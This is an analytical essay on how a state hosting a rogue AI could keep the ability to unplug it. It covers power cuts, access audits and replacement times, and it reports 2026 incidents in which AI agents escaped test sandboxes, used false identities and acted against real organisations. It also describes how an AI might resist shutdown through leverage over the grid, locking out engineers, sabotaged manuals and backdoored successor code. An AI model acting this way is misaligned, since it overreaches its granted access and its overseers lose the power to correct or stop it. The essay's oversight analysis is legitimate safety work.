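Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but it has no central off switch. American organisations run most of the root servers of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, so the US government might be able to shut that system down. Ordinary users would then lose most of the web within about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Any of these measures would at best contain the AI, and someone would still have to find and delete it without using the internet.

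The remaining option is to release other AI programs to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the pulse or the shutdown, though highly speculative. People might be unable to control a hunting program that had enough freedom to beat a rogue AI.

Vermeer remarks that authorities who can identify specific targets might well prefer to cut the power to a data centre rather than use a nuclear pulse. A host in year one can identify those targets, and no other state could stop the AI as easily. The host keeps this advantage only while the AI stays where it is. Each copy that gets out adds to the problem Vermeer could not solve, which is how to stop an AI that has spread.

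### A game in which unplugging failed

Former officials and well-known AI researchers took part in a tabletop exercise in Washington that posed a similar problem. It was based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress. When the AI openly went rogue, the players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged the servers. According to one participant, they still lost. Locking everything down took several months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped look for it.

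This is thin evidence. The account comes from one player, and the defeat rested on the players' judgment, as they largely agreed at the end that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. Whoever writes a scenario also decides how clever its AI is. A game can expose a step that planners forgot, though it cannot supply a value for q. Here the players had forgotten to consider speed. If the autocracy took months to organise the power cut, the AI would have time to leave.

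*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises on uncontrolled AI agents that support the same conclusion. The exercises were meant to find out what officials would want to know and have in a crisis, not to predict one. Across four sessions, players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown at all. They asked for ways to turn off only the riskiest systems, for manual backups, and for a detailed plan written before the crisis. Their preferred response also depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of these responses were incompatible.

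The autocracy owns its data centres, so unlike the American players, it would not need private companies to cooperate. But it would have the same trouble assigning blame. If the grid failed, the ruler would have to work out whether the AI, a foreign enemy or a fallen tree had caused it, and might spend the crucial hours doing so. Smith and colleagues report that players looked for steps worth taking whatever the cause, such as isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised. A host could likewise decide in advance to disconnect the AI's outside cables during any unexplained blackout.

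### What the AI expects the host to do

Even an empty threat works if the AI believes it. The AI knows how many copies it has, which the host can only guess, and because it runs the grid, it may also have a better idea of how much damage a shutdown would do. But it knows less about the ruler's temper. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* retells a story from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies bombers walks freely past the London police because he carries explosive in his jacket, with his hand on the trigger, and they believe he would blow himself up. A ruler known for rash decisions might deter an AI in the same way when a sensible cabinet could not.

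A host's threat to cut the power could still work even if a shutdown would hurt the host more than the AI. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the common claim that a credible threat must do more damage to its target than to the side making it. The target has to believe the threat and mind the result.

A host that does not want to rely on a reputation for madness can commit itself in advance. Slantchev lists reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk as ways to gain credibility. The autocracy might, for instance, fit the substations with mechanical timers that cut the supply unless officials reset them by hand every day. If the AI seized the control room, the power would stop without anyone having to decide that the damage was worth accepting. The timers could also cut the power by mistake, which with C at 70 would be a national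 disaster. And an autocrat who can order the timers installed can also order them removed. Schelling thought that deterrence usually fails because someone sees an option that the threatening government forgot to close off, and a ruler who could be frightened into calling off the timers would leave the AI such an option.

The autocracy must also pair its threat with a promise. In Schelling's story of the robber, the twenty men may have to assure him that they will spare his life, or he has no reason to put down the gun. If the AI expects the autocracy to switch it off as soon as the new dispatchers finish their training, it gains nothing by obeying and may as well start copying itself now. The autocracy would have to make an offer it could visibly keep, such as a fixed amount of computing power for as long as the AI stayed within agreed limits. Without courts to enforce such an offer, the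 AI might give it little weight.

### Partial cuts and rehearsals

A host that is afraid to shut everything down can still make a partial cut. Turning down one data centre for a week will not end the AI, but it takes away computing power that the AI wants. If the cut does 5 units of harm to the host and would stop an encroachment that does 20, it is worth making whenever the chance of success is better than one in four. The ruler could believably threaten a cut of that size long after the threat of a full shutdown had stopped being believable.

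The main practical danger is that the AI may choose which work to drop. If told to manage with half the power, it could keep its own projects running and neglect its work on the grid, so that the public suffers and the host gives in. Staff therefore need to know which servers do which jobs, and to choose for themselves what to shut off at the breaker. A partial cut also warns the AI that worse may follow, which is a reason to disconnect the outside cables at the same time.

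Restoring power quickly under pressure would be worse for the ruler than never having cut it. Schelling observed that a small dispute can come to represent a whole relationship, as when legislators use a test vote to judge how later votes will go. If the ruler restored full power after two days of complaints from the air force, the AI would learn roughly what to expect in a larger quarrel.

Rehearsals are the best way to find out whether the host could carry out the full threat. Staff might take one site off the grid for an hour, stop its generators and disconnect its cables while human dispatchers run the power system. They would discover problems such as a generator that starts by itself or a deputy who has lost the key. Practice also lowers C, because the dispatchers keep their skills, and it shows the AI that people will obey the order.

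The AI's good behaviour in a drill proves much less. It expects the power to come back, so it has good reason to cooperate, and it can study the procedure while it does. Unannounced drills are more revealing but also more dangerous, because an AI that cannot tell a drill from a real shutdown might set off whatever it has prepared, such as a transfer of its weights abroad. The host would want to disconnect the data cables before cutting the power, and to have people watching for any activity abroad.

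Foreign analysts could look for signs of such drills. If a 100-megawatt load shuts off for an hour, the drop may show up in satellite heat readings of the two sites or in the flow of electricity across a shared border. Years without such a drop would be a reason to doubt that the people on shift have ever tried to cut the power, though they would not prove that the host has lost the ability to do so.

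## Tracing which state systems the AI can reach

If the ruler orders a power cut by telephone and the AI runs the telephone network, the order may never arrive. Before the host relies on its switch, someone has to find out which state systems the AI can reach, meaning which ones it can read, change or shut down, directly or through another system.

The host may grant the AI access to a system for a particular job. Access may also accumulate as officials add tasks without withdrawing the permissions that came with earlier ones. Or the AI may break into a system. For a sheltered AI, granted and accumulated access may matter more than break-ins, because some of the jobs a host wants done put the AI in charge of the systems that people would use to watch or stop it.

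### Access that comes with the job

Suppose the autocracy's cyber service, which already uses the AI against foreign networks, also asks it to defend the government's own. To do this, the AI has to read activity logs, block suspicious connections and lock accounts that an intruder may have stolen. Officials would need the same logs to see what the AI was doing, and engineers would need the same accounts to stop it. The AI could lock an engineer out and report that her account looked compromised, and her superiors would struggle to tell whether it was doing its job. Similarly, an AI that watches the population for plots can also watch the officials who might plan to shut it down.

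Accumulated access is harder to spot because no official ever approves the whole of it. Dispatching the grid requires remote control of substations, and two of those substations feed the AI's own data centres. The energy minister signed the order to prevent blackouts, but the order also gave the AI some control over its own electricity supply.

An auditor can trace the AI's full reach by listing every system on which it has an account, adding every system that those can alter, and repeating the second step until the list stops growing. In the autocracy, the AI is allowed to reset staff passwords because network defence requires it, and the official who approved this saw only a request about passwords. But the permission also gives the AI influence over the log-in system, which controls which badges work, and the badges open the substations where engineers would have to cut the power.

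Using permitted access also doesn't set off alarms. If an AI with a single host broke into the general staff's network and was discovered, the host might shut it down. Asking for access and giving a good reason would be much less risky.

### The AI as an insider

Security agencies use the term "insider risk" for the risk that someone will do harm with access their organisation gave them. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum from June 2026, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues apply the American government's version of the concept to AI models. They reduce it to two elements: authorised access to information, networks, staff or other important resources, and actions that can damage national security. The insider need not intend harm, since the official definitions also cover carelessness and mistakes.

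Authorised access can include a "special understanding" of the organisation, which is difficult to take back. The autocracy could quickly change every password, but it could not be sure of erasing what the AI had learned in years of defending the network. Britain's AISI has used leading models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. This work is useful, but it would also show a rogue AI where its host was weakest.

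As evidence for the first element, Pistillo and colleagues describe how quickly the American government has brought AI models into its systems. Models now run on the Department of War's classified networks, and GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use the platform to build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. None of these models is a rogue AI, but a state that sheltered one to gain an advantage would have similar reasons to give it access quickly.

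The evidence for the second element comes mostly from experiments. Models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights. Some have also secretly used forbidden tools or tried to disable the system overseeing them. Both behaviours would help an insider gain more access and avoid detection. The memorandum concedes that misbehaviour in tests designed to provoke it does not show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

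Existing insider-risk programmes may miss all this because most define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". An AI could therefore pose a greater risk than an employee with the same access, because nobody runs the same checks on it. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under hostile conditions that resemble its actual job, monitoring it continuously so that staff can block harmful actions, and adding controls that still work if the model evades both the tests and the monitoring. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour would disqualify a model, and how to contain it and withdraw its authority.

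A host could adopt only part of this programme. Any sensible list of disqualifying behaviour would exclude a rogue AI, so a host that shelters one has already decided to ignore that rule. Testing would help only if the AI did not recognise the test, and AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent confined to a test environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was. Continuous monitoring looks more useful, as long as the AI does not run it.

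A state can arrest a person who locks it out of its own systems, but it can't arrest an AI. Pistillo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. One of their own examples is Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco who had legitimate administrative access to its fibre-optic network. In 2008 he refused to give his superiors the passwords, and for 12 days the city could not administer the network, although it kept running. He gave them up to the mayor, who visited him in jail. The autocracy could also find that every service still worked but that it had no way to change who controlled them.

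### What AI systems can break into

An AI that was good enough at hacking would not need permission to reach state systems, and evidence of AI hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run, without human help.

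Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI gave the models a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

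The conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users or old equipment, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons.

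These conditions make the result a poor guide to how a well-staffed bank would fare, but several of them would also hold in the autocracy. No developer could enforce safeguards on a rogue AI. The AI would start inside the government's networks with valid accounts, a better position than any that AISI gave its models. If the cyber service had handed network defence to the AI, there might also be no active defender against it. But a real government network is bigger and messier than Zero Energy, and somebody working on it might notice something wrong.

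Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The best-protected systems may therefore still keep such a model out. A host would be unwise to count on this lasting, since AISI's chief executive, quoted by Constantin, had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer than it did.

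The AI may be able to reach more systems than a list of its permissions shows. The host's surest way to keep a system out of the AI's reach is to leave the system off every network and have people work it by hand.

### Agents that overstepped in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI agents reached real systems without approval. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment before the break-in. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April, according to Android Authority. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left a live connection.

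One of Anthropic's models compromised a company's application, then stopped on its own after concluding that the system was not part of the exercise. Anthropic said that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions before hearing about them (Fortune, 2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

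Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US federal, state and local government websites. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, as if it had been a witness. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A developer can do that when its own staff control the connection, but a host that had let the AI manage its networks might not be able to.

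AISI's own incident resembles the autocracy's problem more closely, because the agents did not have to escape. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer project to accept malicious code, but a human reviewer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

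The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the 28th and contained the incident within about an hour. The team found the transfers through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. The autocracy could easily make the same mistake by approving a data link in year one and never reconsidering it as the AI improved.

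Anthropic has since built an automatic monitor for its own tests. When an agent tries to escape a test environment, the monitor blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The autocracy could build a similar monitor, but it would need people or software independent of the AI to run it.

In all these incidents, the agents were pursuing tasks people had assigned them. None was seeking a patron or a country to shelter it, and AISI is not certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The incidents are good evidence that agents can reach systems nobody meant them to touch, and that the systems' owners may not notice. They provide little evidence of what a rogue AI would do with a host, though one trying to stay hidden would presumably be harder to catch.

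### An audit of the autocracy

The auditor should work from paper records and inspect the cables in person, because the AI could alter an electronic inventory. The entries below are invented and describe the autocracy in its third year.

| System | Who granted access | Who could revoke it | Does revocation pass through the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link for foreign operations | Ruler | Head of the cyber service | No, if staff unplug the cable |
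| Defence of government networks | Head of the cyber service | Network administrators | Yes, the AI can lock their accounts |
| Staff log-in system | Nobody, it came with network defence | Interior minister | Yes, the ministry's own staff log in through it |
| Cameras and phone records | Interior minister | Interior minister | Partly, technicians can unplug equipment but the AI assigns their work |
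| Telephone network | Nobody, it came with surveillance | State telephone company | Yes, the order would travel over it |
| Grid dispatch | Energy minister | Energy minister | Partly, a manual mode exists but few people can use it |
| Substations feeding the data centres | Nobody, they came with grid dispatch | Energy minister | No, if engineers open the breakers by hand |
| Door badges at both sites | Nobody, they came with the log-in system | Site directors | Yes, unless the guards have metal keys |
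| Military planning files | Air force chief | Ruler | No, officers carry the files in on drives |
| Live positions of army units | Air force chief, to improve the plans | General staff | Yes, the AI manages the link |
| Anything the AI has taken | Nobody | Unknown | Unknown |

The host might need the log-in system, the telephones, the substations and the door badges to shut the AI down, but the AI has access to all four without any official having decided to give it. The log-in system deserves attention first because several other systems depend on it. If a few administrators had separate accounts on machines that the AI had never managed, they could withdraw much of its access without its cooperation. Metal keys could replace the door badges and a courier could carry the ruler's orders instead of the telephones, both at almost no cost.

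People from outside the cyber service need to fill in the last row, using their own equipment. Otherwise the host would be asking the AI to search for its own break-ins. The auditor should also test every "no" by having staff withdraw the access for an hour and confirm on separate instruments that it is gone. If the only confirmation is a message on a screen that the AI controls, the entry should be "yes".

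## Measuring how long it would take to replace the AI

An energy minister could take grid dispatch away from the AI in an afternoon by having engineers switch the substations to manual. Finding enough people who can run the grid by hand would take far longer, and until they are ready, her power to revoke the AI's access is of little use. The AI's leverage from any job therefore depends on how long the host would need to restore the service without it and how long the country could go without the service.

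### Lock-in and hold-up

Economists call this kind of problem vendor lock-in. A customer stays with a supplier because leaving costs too much, even if a rival has become cheaper or better. The expense of leaving is called the switching cost. Some of it is new equipment, but often the larger part comes from what the customer has built around the old product, such as staff habits and programs that work only with it.

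Investments like these lose most of their value if the relationship ends. The economist Oliver Williamson made them central to *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He argued that a buyer may start with many bidders, but once the buyer and the winner have invested in working together, the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. The supplier can then demand better terms than it first accepted, which economists call hold-up.

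Suppose a ministry pays 10 million a year for software. A rival would charge the same, but switching would cost 30 million once, mostly for retraining. Over five years, switching would cost 80 million including the software, so the current supplier can raise its price to almost 16 million a year before the ministry would save money by leaving. A ministry that looked only one year ahead would accept a rise of almost 30 million to avoid the one-time cost of 30 million, and might do so every year for five years.

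A sheltered AI would be more likely to ask for computing power, a faster data link or an end to some inspections than for money. Granting each request might do the host less harm than replacing the AI would, so officials who considered the requests one at a time would grant them all.

Hold-up can also work against the supplier. The AI has spent three years learning the autocracy's grid and police files, and most of that knowledge would be of little use to another host. But the AI keeps its general skills wherever it runs, while the retired dispatchers lose some of theirs each year.

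### Comparing two lengths of time

Planners who prepare organisations for breakdowns ask how long a service can be missing before the damage becomes unacceptable. They call this the maximum tolerable downtime. An analyst can compare it with the replacement time, which is how long the host would need to restore the service without the AI:

gap = replacement time − maximum tolerable downtime

If the gap is zero or negative, the host can dismiss the AI and wait for a replacement. A positive gap is the number of days the country would spend in a condition its rulers consider unacceptable.

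The analyst must first decide what counts as restoring a service. If the host insists on work as good as the AI's, it may never be able to replace the AI. A better standard is the minimum service the country could live with. For the grid, that might mean steady power for hospitals and waterworks, and power on most days for most factories.

The figures below are invented and describe the autocracy in its third year.

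| Service | Maximum tolerable downtime | Replacement time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 180 days | 120 days | None (60 days to spare) |
| Military planning, in peacetime | 90 days | 60 days | None (30 days to spare) |
| Surveillance | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Grid dispatch | 2 days | 300 days | 298 days |

The public would not notice a pause in foreign hacking, and within four months the cyber service could set up an open-weight model and hire people to work with it. Officers still remember how to plan by hand. The old security service has its own files, but it would need three months to rebuild the analysis of phone records. Grid dispatch is far worse off, because the country can bear only two days of disorder and training new dispatchers takes most of a year.

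Counting the services in which the host could do without the AI understates the AI's leverage, because the AI can use its control of one service to win a dispute about another. Suppose it wants to keep its foreign data link open and threatens to stop all its work if the host closes it. The ruler could do without the AI in cyber operations and planning, and could perhaps endure two bad months without it in surveillance. But he could not do without it on the grid, so he leaves the link open, even though the dispute is about cyber operations.

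The same reasoning shows where the host should spend its money. Cutting the replacement time for cyber operations from 120 days to 30 would leave the ruler just as exposed. If the host paid a few dozen dispatchers to stay in practice, they could take over within two days, which would close the gap in grid dispatch and leave surveillance as the worst of the four. The host could also increase the downtime it can tolerate. Generators and fuel for hospitals and waterworks might raise it from 2 days to 10, which would be far too little by itself but would give recalled retirees time to arrive.

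Both lengths of time can change. In a war, the army might tolerate only three days without planning, which would turn 30 days to spare into a gap of 57 days. Replacement times can also add up. If the same engineers had to rebuild surveillance before starting on the grid, the grid would take 390 days. The people who supply the estimates also have their own interests, so an air force chief who likes the AI will give a longer estimate than a minister who wants it gone.

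### The Pentagon removes Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove Claude, an AI model its staff had come to rely on, over a contract dispute with Anthropic, the company that made it. Claude was not a rogue AI, but the case shows how long it took to replace and which parts of the work were slow.

Claude was the first leading AI model on the government's classified networks, and until recently it was the only model allowed to run in classified settings. It got there through Anthropic's partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a defence software company. The Pentagon seems to have noticed its dependence on Claude only after Anthropic asked about a military operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts how Anthropic asked Palantir whether American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.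 Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but the Pentagon saw a possible threat to its access. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, began to worry that the software might fail or refuse during the next operation, and he warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

The two sides were already negotiating over limits on Claude's use. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted it for every lawful purpose. In mid-February an official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said cutting ties was possible but would require "an orderly replacement". Cancelling the contract would not have hurt Anthropic much. It was worth up to $200 million, while the company's annual revenue was $14 billion, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic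 punishment* (2026).

On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth then announced he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider.

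The Pentagon was using Claude in the war on Iran at the time. Its chief digital and AI officer said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the products it was using (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Some parts of the military gave up Claude more readily. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use it in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, 2026).

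Other users resisted the change. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) quotes staff and contractors who thought Claude was better than its rivals. One official said people had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the removal, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline.

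An official who wants to keep a tool can thus lengthen its replacement time just by working slowly. If the air force chief in the autocracy preferred the AI to its successor, he could keep finding reasons why the new system was not ready, without having to defy the ruler.

The six months ran out on 27 August, or in early September if counted from the formal designation in March. *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026), from the Russian business site BFM.ru, reported on 26 August that the Pentagon had removed 90 per cent of Anthropic's products. On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, Michael gave the same figure for the classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September. So some classified work still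 ran on Claude after the deadline. Both figures are round, but they suggest that replacing the last tenth was slow.

### What took the time

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that swapping models was simple, and the magazine put the time in minutes. The rest of the work was harder and involved software, permissions and people.

Staff had to remove Claude from each program that used it. Reuters found that developers had built many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Each replacement also needed security approval. The head of one government contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing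 Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

Operators who had used Claude for months had also learned which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The autocracy's replacement time should therefore run until its staff can catch the new system's errors, which may be long after the system is switched on.

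How much a user loses also depends on what the model is connected to. One official who personally pays for Claude told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, such as one to an email inbox. Michael, who had led the dispute with Anthropic and had a strong reason to report success, said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude.

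One reading of the case favours the state. It removed most of a deeply embedded AI in a little over six months, compared with a forecast of 12 to 18, during a war and against the wishes of many users. By Michael's account, it also finished early with Maven, which had looked like one of the hardest parts. A government that cares enough can apparently shorten its own procedures, and the outsiders who said it would take longer may have been estimating how long it would take in normal times.

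The Pentagon's missed deadline may be a worse sign for a host, because the Pentagon had advantages that a host would be unlikely to have. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, Elon Musk's company xAI also gained access, and an official had told Axios that rival models were "just behind" Claude. Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than like an agent acting alone, Kahn said, and it had no connection to weapons. Most importantly, Claude kept working while the Pentagon replaced it, so the department had almost no downtime even though the replacement took more than six months. If a host's AI stopped without warning, the host would have to go without it until a replacement was ready.

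Both readings are fair. The Pentagon could overrule Anthropic, so the company had not captured it. But the Pentagon depended on Anthropic's product enough to keep using it in wartime after officially calling it a danger to national security.

### Horizon and Starlink

Customers can stay locked in to suppliers of ordinary infrastructure for much longer, as two examples show. Britain's Post Office uses Horizon, a computer system from the Japanese company Fujitsu, to record sales and accounts in more than 11,000 branches. Faults in Horizon made money seem to be missing, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches in cases that relied on its figures. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon had contained serious bugs.

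Even after the judgment, the Post Office could not leave Fujitsu, whose Horizon system had ruined lives. It had already given up an attempt to replace Horizon with IBM's help. A later project to build its own system was supposed to cost about £180 million, but by 2024 estimates had risen to around £1 billion, and the Post Office changed its plans again. In 2025 it paid about £41 million to extend Fujitsu's contract to March 2027, more than seven years after the judgment.

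Fujitsu kept the work without needing to threaten anyone, and it had voiced reservations about staying. The Post Office was locked in because its thousands of counters could not trade for long without the system, and it had no replacement ready. An AI could likewise become irreplaceable without making any demands, and the host's anger would not shorten the time needed to replace it.

Ukraine's experience with Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, comes closer to hold-up. The first terminals arrived within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and by mid-2023 Ukraine had about 42,000, many of them at the front. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep paying for the service, which it said might cost nearly $400 million over the next year. Musk soon publicly withdrew the demand for funding, and the Pentagon signed a contract in 2023.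 Musk had also limited a Ukrainian military operation by refusing a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In early 2025 American negotiators reportedly raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report.

Running Starlink in Ukraine was expensive, so SpaceX's request for money does not prove bad faith. But the request came after Ukrainian units had organised themselves around Starlink, which made it very hard to refuse. The nearest rival, the European operator Eutelsat, had about 650 satellites in low orbit in early 2025, compared with roughly 7,000 for Starlink. A unit at the front might tolerate a few hours without a connection, but building an equal network would take years. Ukraine's position resembled the autocracy's in grid dispatch, except that Ukraine had friendly governments to help it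 pay and bargain.

### Why an AI would be harder to replace than a vendor

A state has ways of dealing with a company that it would not have with a sheltered AI. The Pentagon's most effective measure against Anthropic was legal. The company said the supply-chain label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the contract was worth. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in its favour, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to rehear the case. They warned in a brief that the ruling would threaten every defence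 contractor, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

Both sides accepted that judges could settle that dispute, however it ends. The autocracy could not sue, fine or buy its AI. Williamson saw merging with a supplier as a main remedy for severe hold-up, but a merger relies on owners who can sell their control of the supplier. The autocracy already owns the machines and still cannot correct the AI running on them.

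The autocracy may also have no equally capable replacement for the AI. The Pentagon is spreading its work across several suppliers, and by the end of August its unclassified portal offered Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The autocracy, by contrast, might have only open-weight models to choose from. These would be less useful for the grid than for cyber operations, because someone would first have to connect a model to the control rooms, test it and train people to supervise it.

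The AI might also be the only one able to explain how its work is done, because it wrote the dispatch software, set the alarms and decided which records to keep. Engineers planning a successor would be tempted to ask it for a manual, a training course and an estimate of how long the change would take. If the AI wanted to stay, it could write a manual that covered normal operation but left out rare failures, or build a simulator that taught trainees to wait for its advice. It could also supply its successor's code and include a backdoor for itself. A departing company has similar reasons to be unhelpful, but its customer can hire former employees who know the work.

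The host can guard against some of this by having people the AI has never trained write the procedures, using records from before it arrived. Retired dispatchers would be valuable, but there will be fewer of them each year. The new team could then run one region of the grid without contact with the AI for a day, then for a week, and then through a winter peak in demand. If the region keeps its power through the peak, that is better evidence of a shorter replacement time than any progress report the AI helped write.

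## Estimating the damage if the AI stopped working

If the autocracy's AI refused to run the grid tomorrow, the country would need about 300 days to train enough people to take over. But if the AI stopped all its work, it would also remove the host's main reason for leaving it switched on, so refusal may be a weaker threat than the 300-day estimate suggests.

In year three the ruler would not cut the power, because the host would lose 70 without the AI's services and a cut could be expected to prevent a loss of only 40. If the AI stops by itself, the host loses the 70 anyway. Cutting the power then adds almost nothing to the loss, so even a 40 per cent chance of ending the AI is worth taking. The AI could reduce the risk of a power cut by stopping only briefly and offering to resume on better terms, since the host would then still have something to lose.

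### What a stoppage costs, with and without notice

The harm from a stoppage depends on how much each day without the service hurts, how long the host needs to replace the AI, and how early it starts. If the host rebuilds a service at a steady pace from the day it learns of the danger, then

damage = ½ × d × (R − n)² ÷ R

Here d is the harm from one day without service, R is the number of days needed to replace the service, and n is the number of days' notice. When the AI stops, the host still lacks a share (R − n) ÷ R of the service. Restoring that share takes another R − n days, during which the average shortfall is half the initial one. With notice of R days or more, the damage is zero.

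The table applies this to the autocracy. The daily harms are invented, and one unit is the harm from a day without cyber operations.

| Service | Daily harm | Replacement time | No notice | 60 days' notice | 150 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 1 | 120 days | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Military planning | 1 | 60 days | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 3 | 90 days | 135 | 15 | 0 |
| Grid dispatch | 10 | 300 days | 1,500 | 960 | 375 |
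| All four | | | 1,725 | 990 | 375 |

If the host gets notice equal to half the time it needs to replace the AI, the damage to the grid falls by three quarters. This is a problem for the AI, because threatening to stop also gives the host notice. If the AI announces in January that it may stop in June, the host can spend five months training dispatchers. The formula is only a rough guide, since real recoveries happen in jumps and a blackout in January does more harm than one in May.

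### The Soviet advisers in China

In the summer of 1960 the Soviet Union recalled all its technical advisers from China within weeks. The two communist states had been allies since 1950, and Soviet factories and experts were central to China's plans for industry. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) describes the main programme, the 156 Projects, which was worth about 45 per cent of China's GDP in 1949.

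The Soviet Union sent experts as well as machines to China. The experts were supposed to stay for three years on average. They helped choose sites, directed construction and showed technicians how to run the equipment. They also taught mathematics, physics and chemistry to engineers and quality control to supervisors. The Soviet foreign ministry counted 5,092 technical personnel who worked in China between 1952 and 1959.

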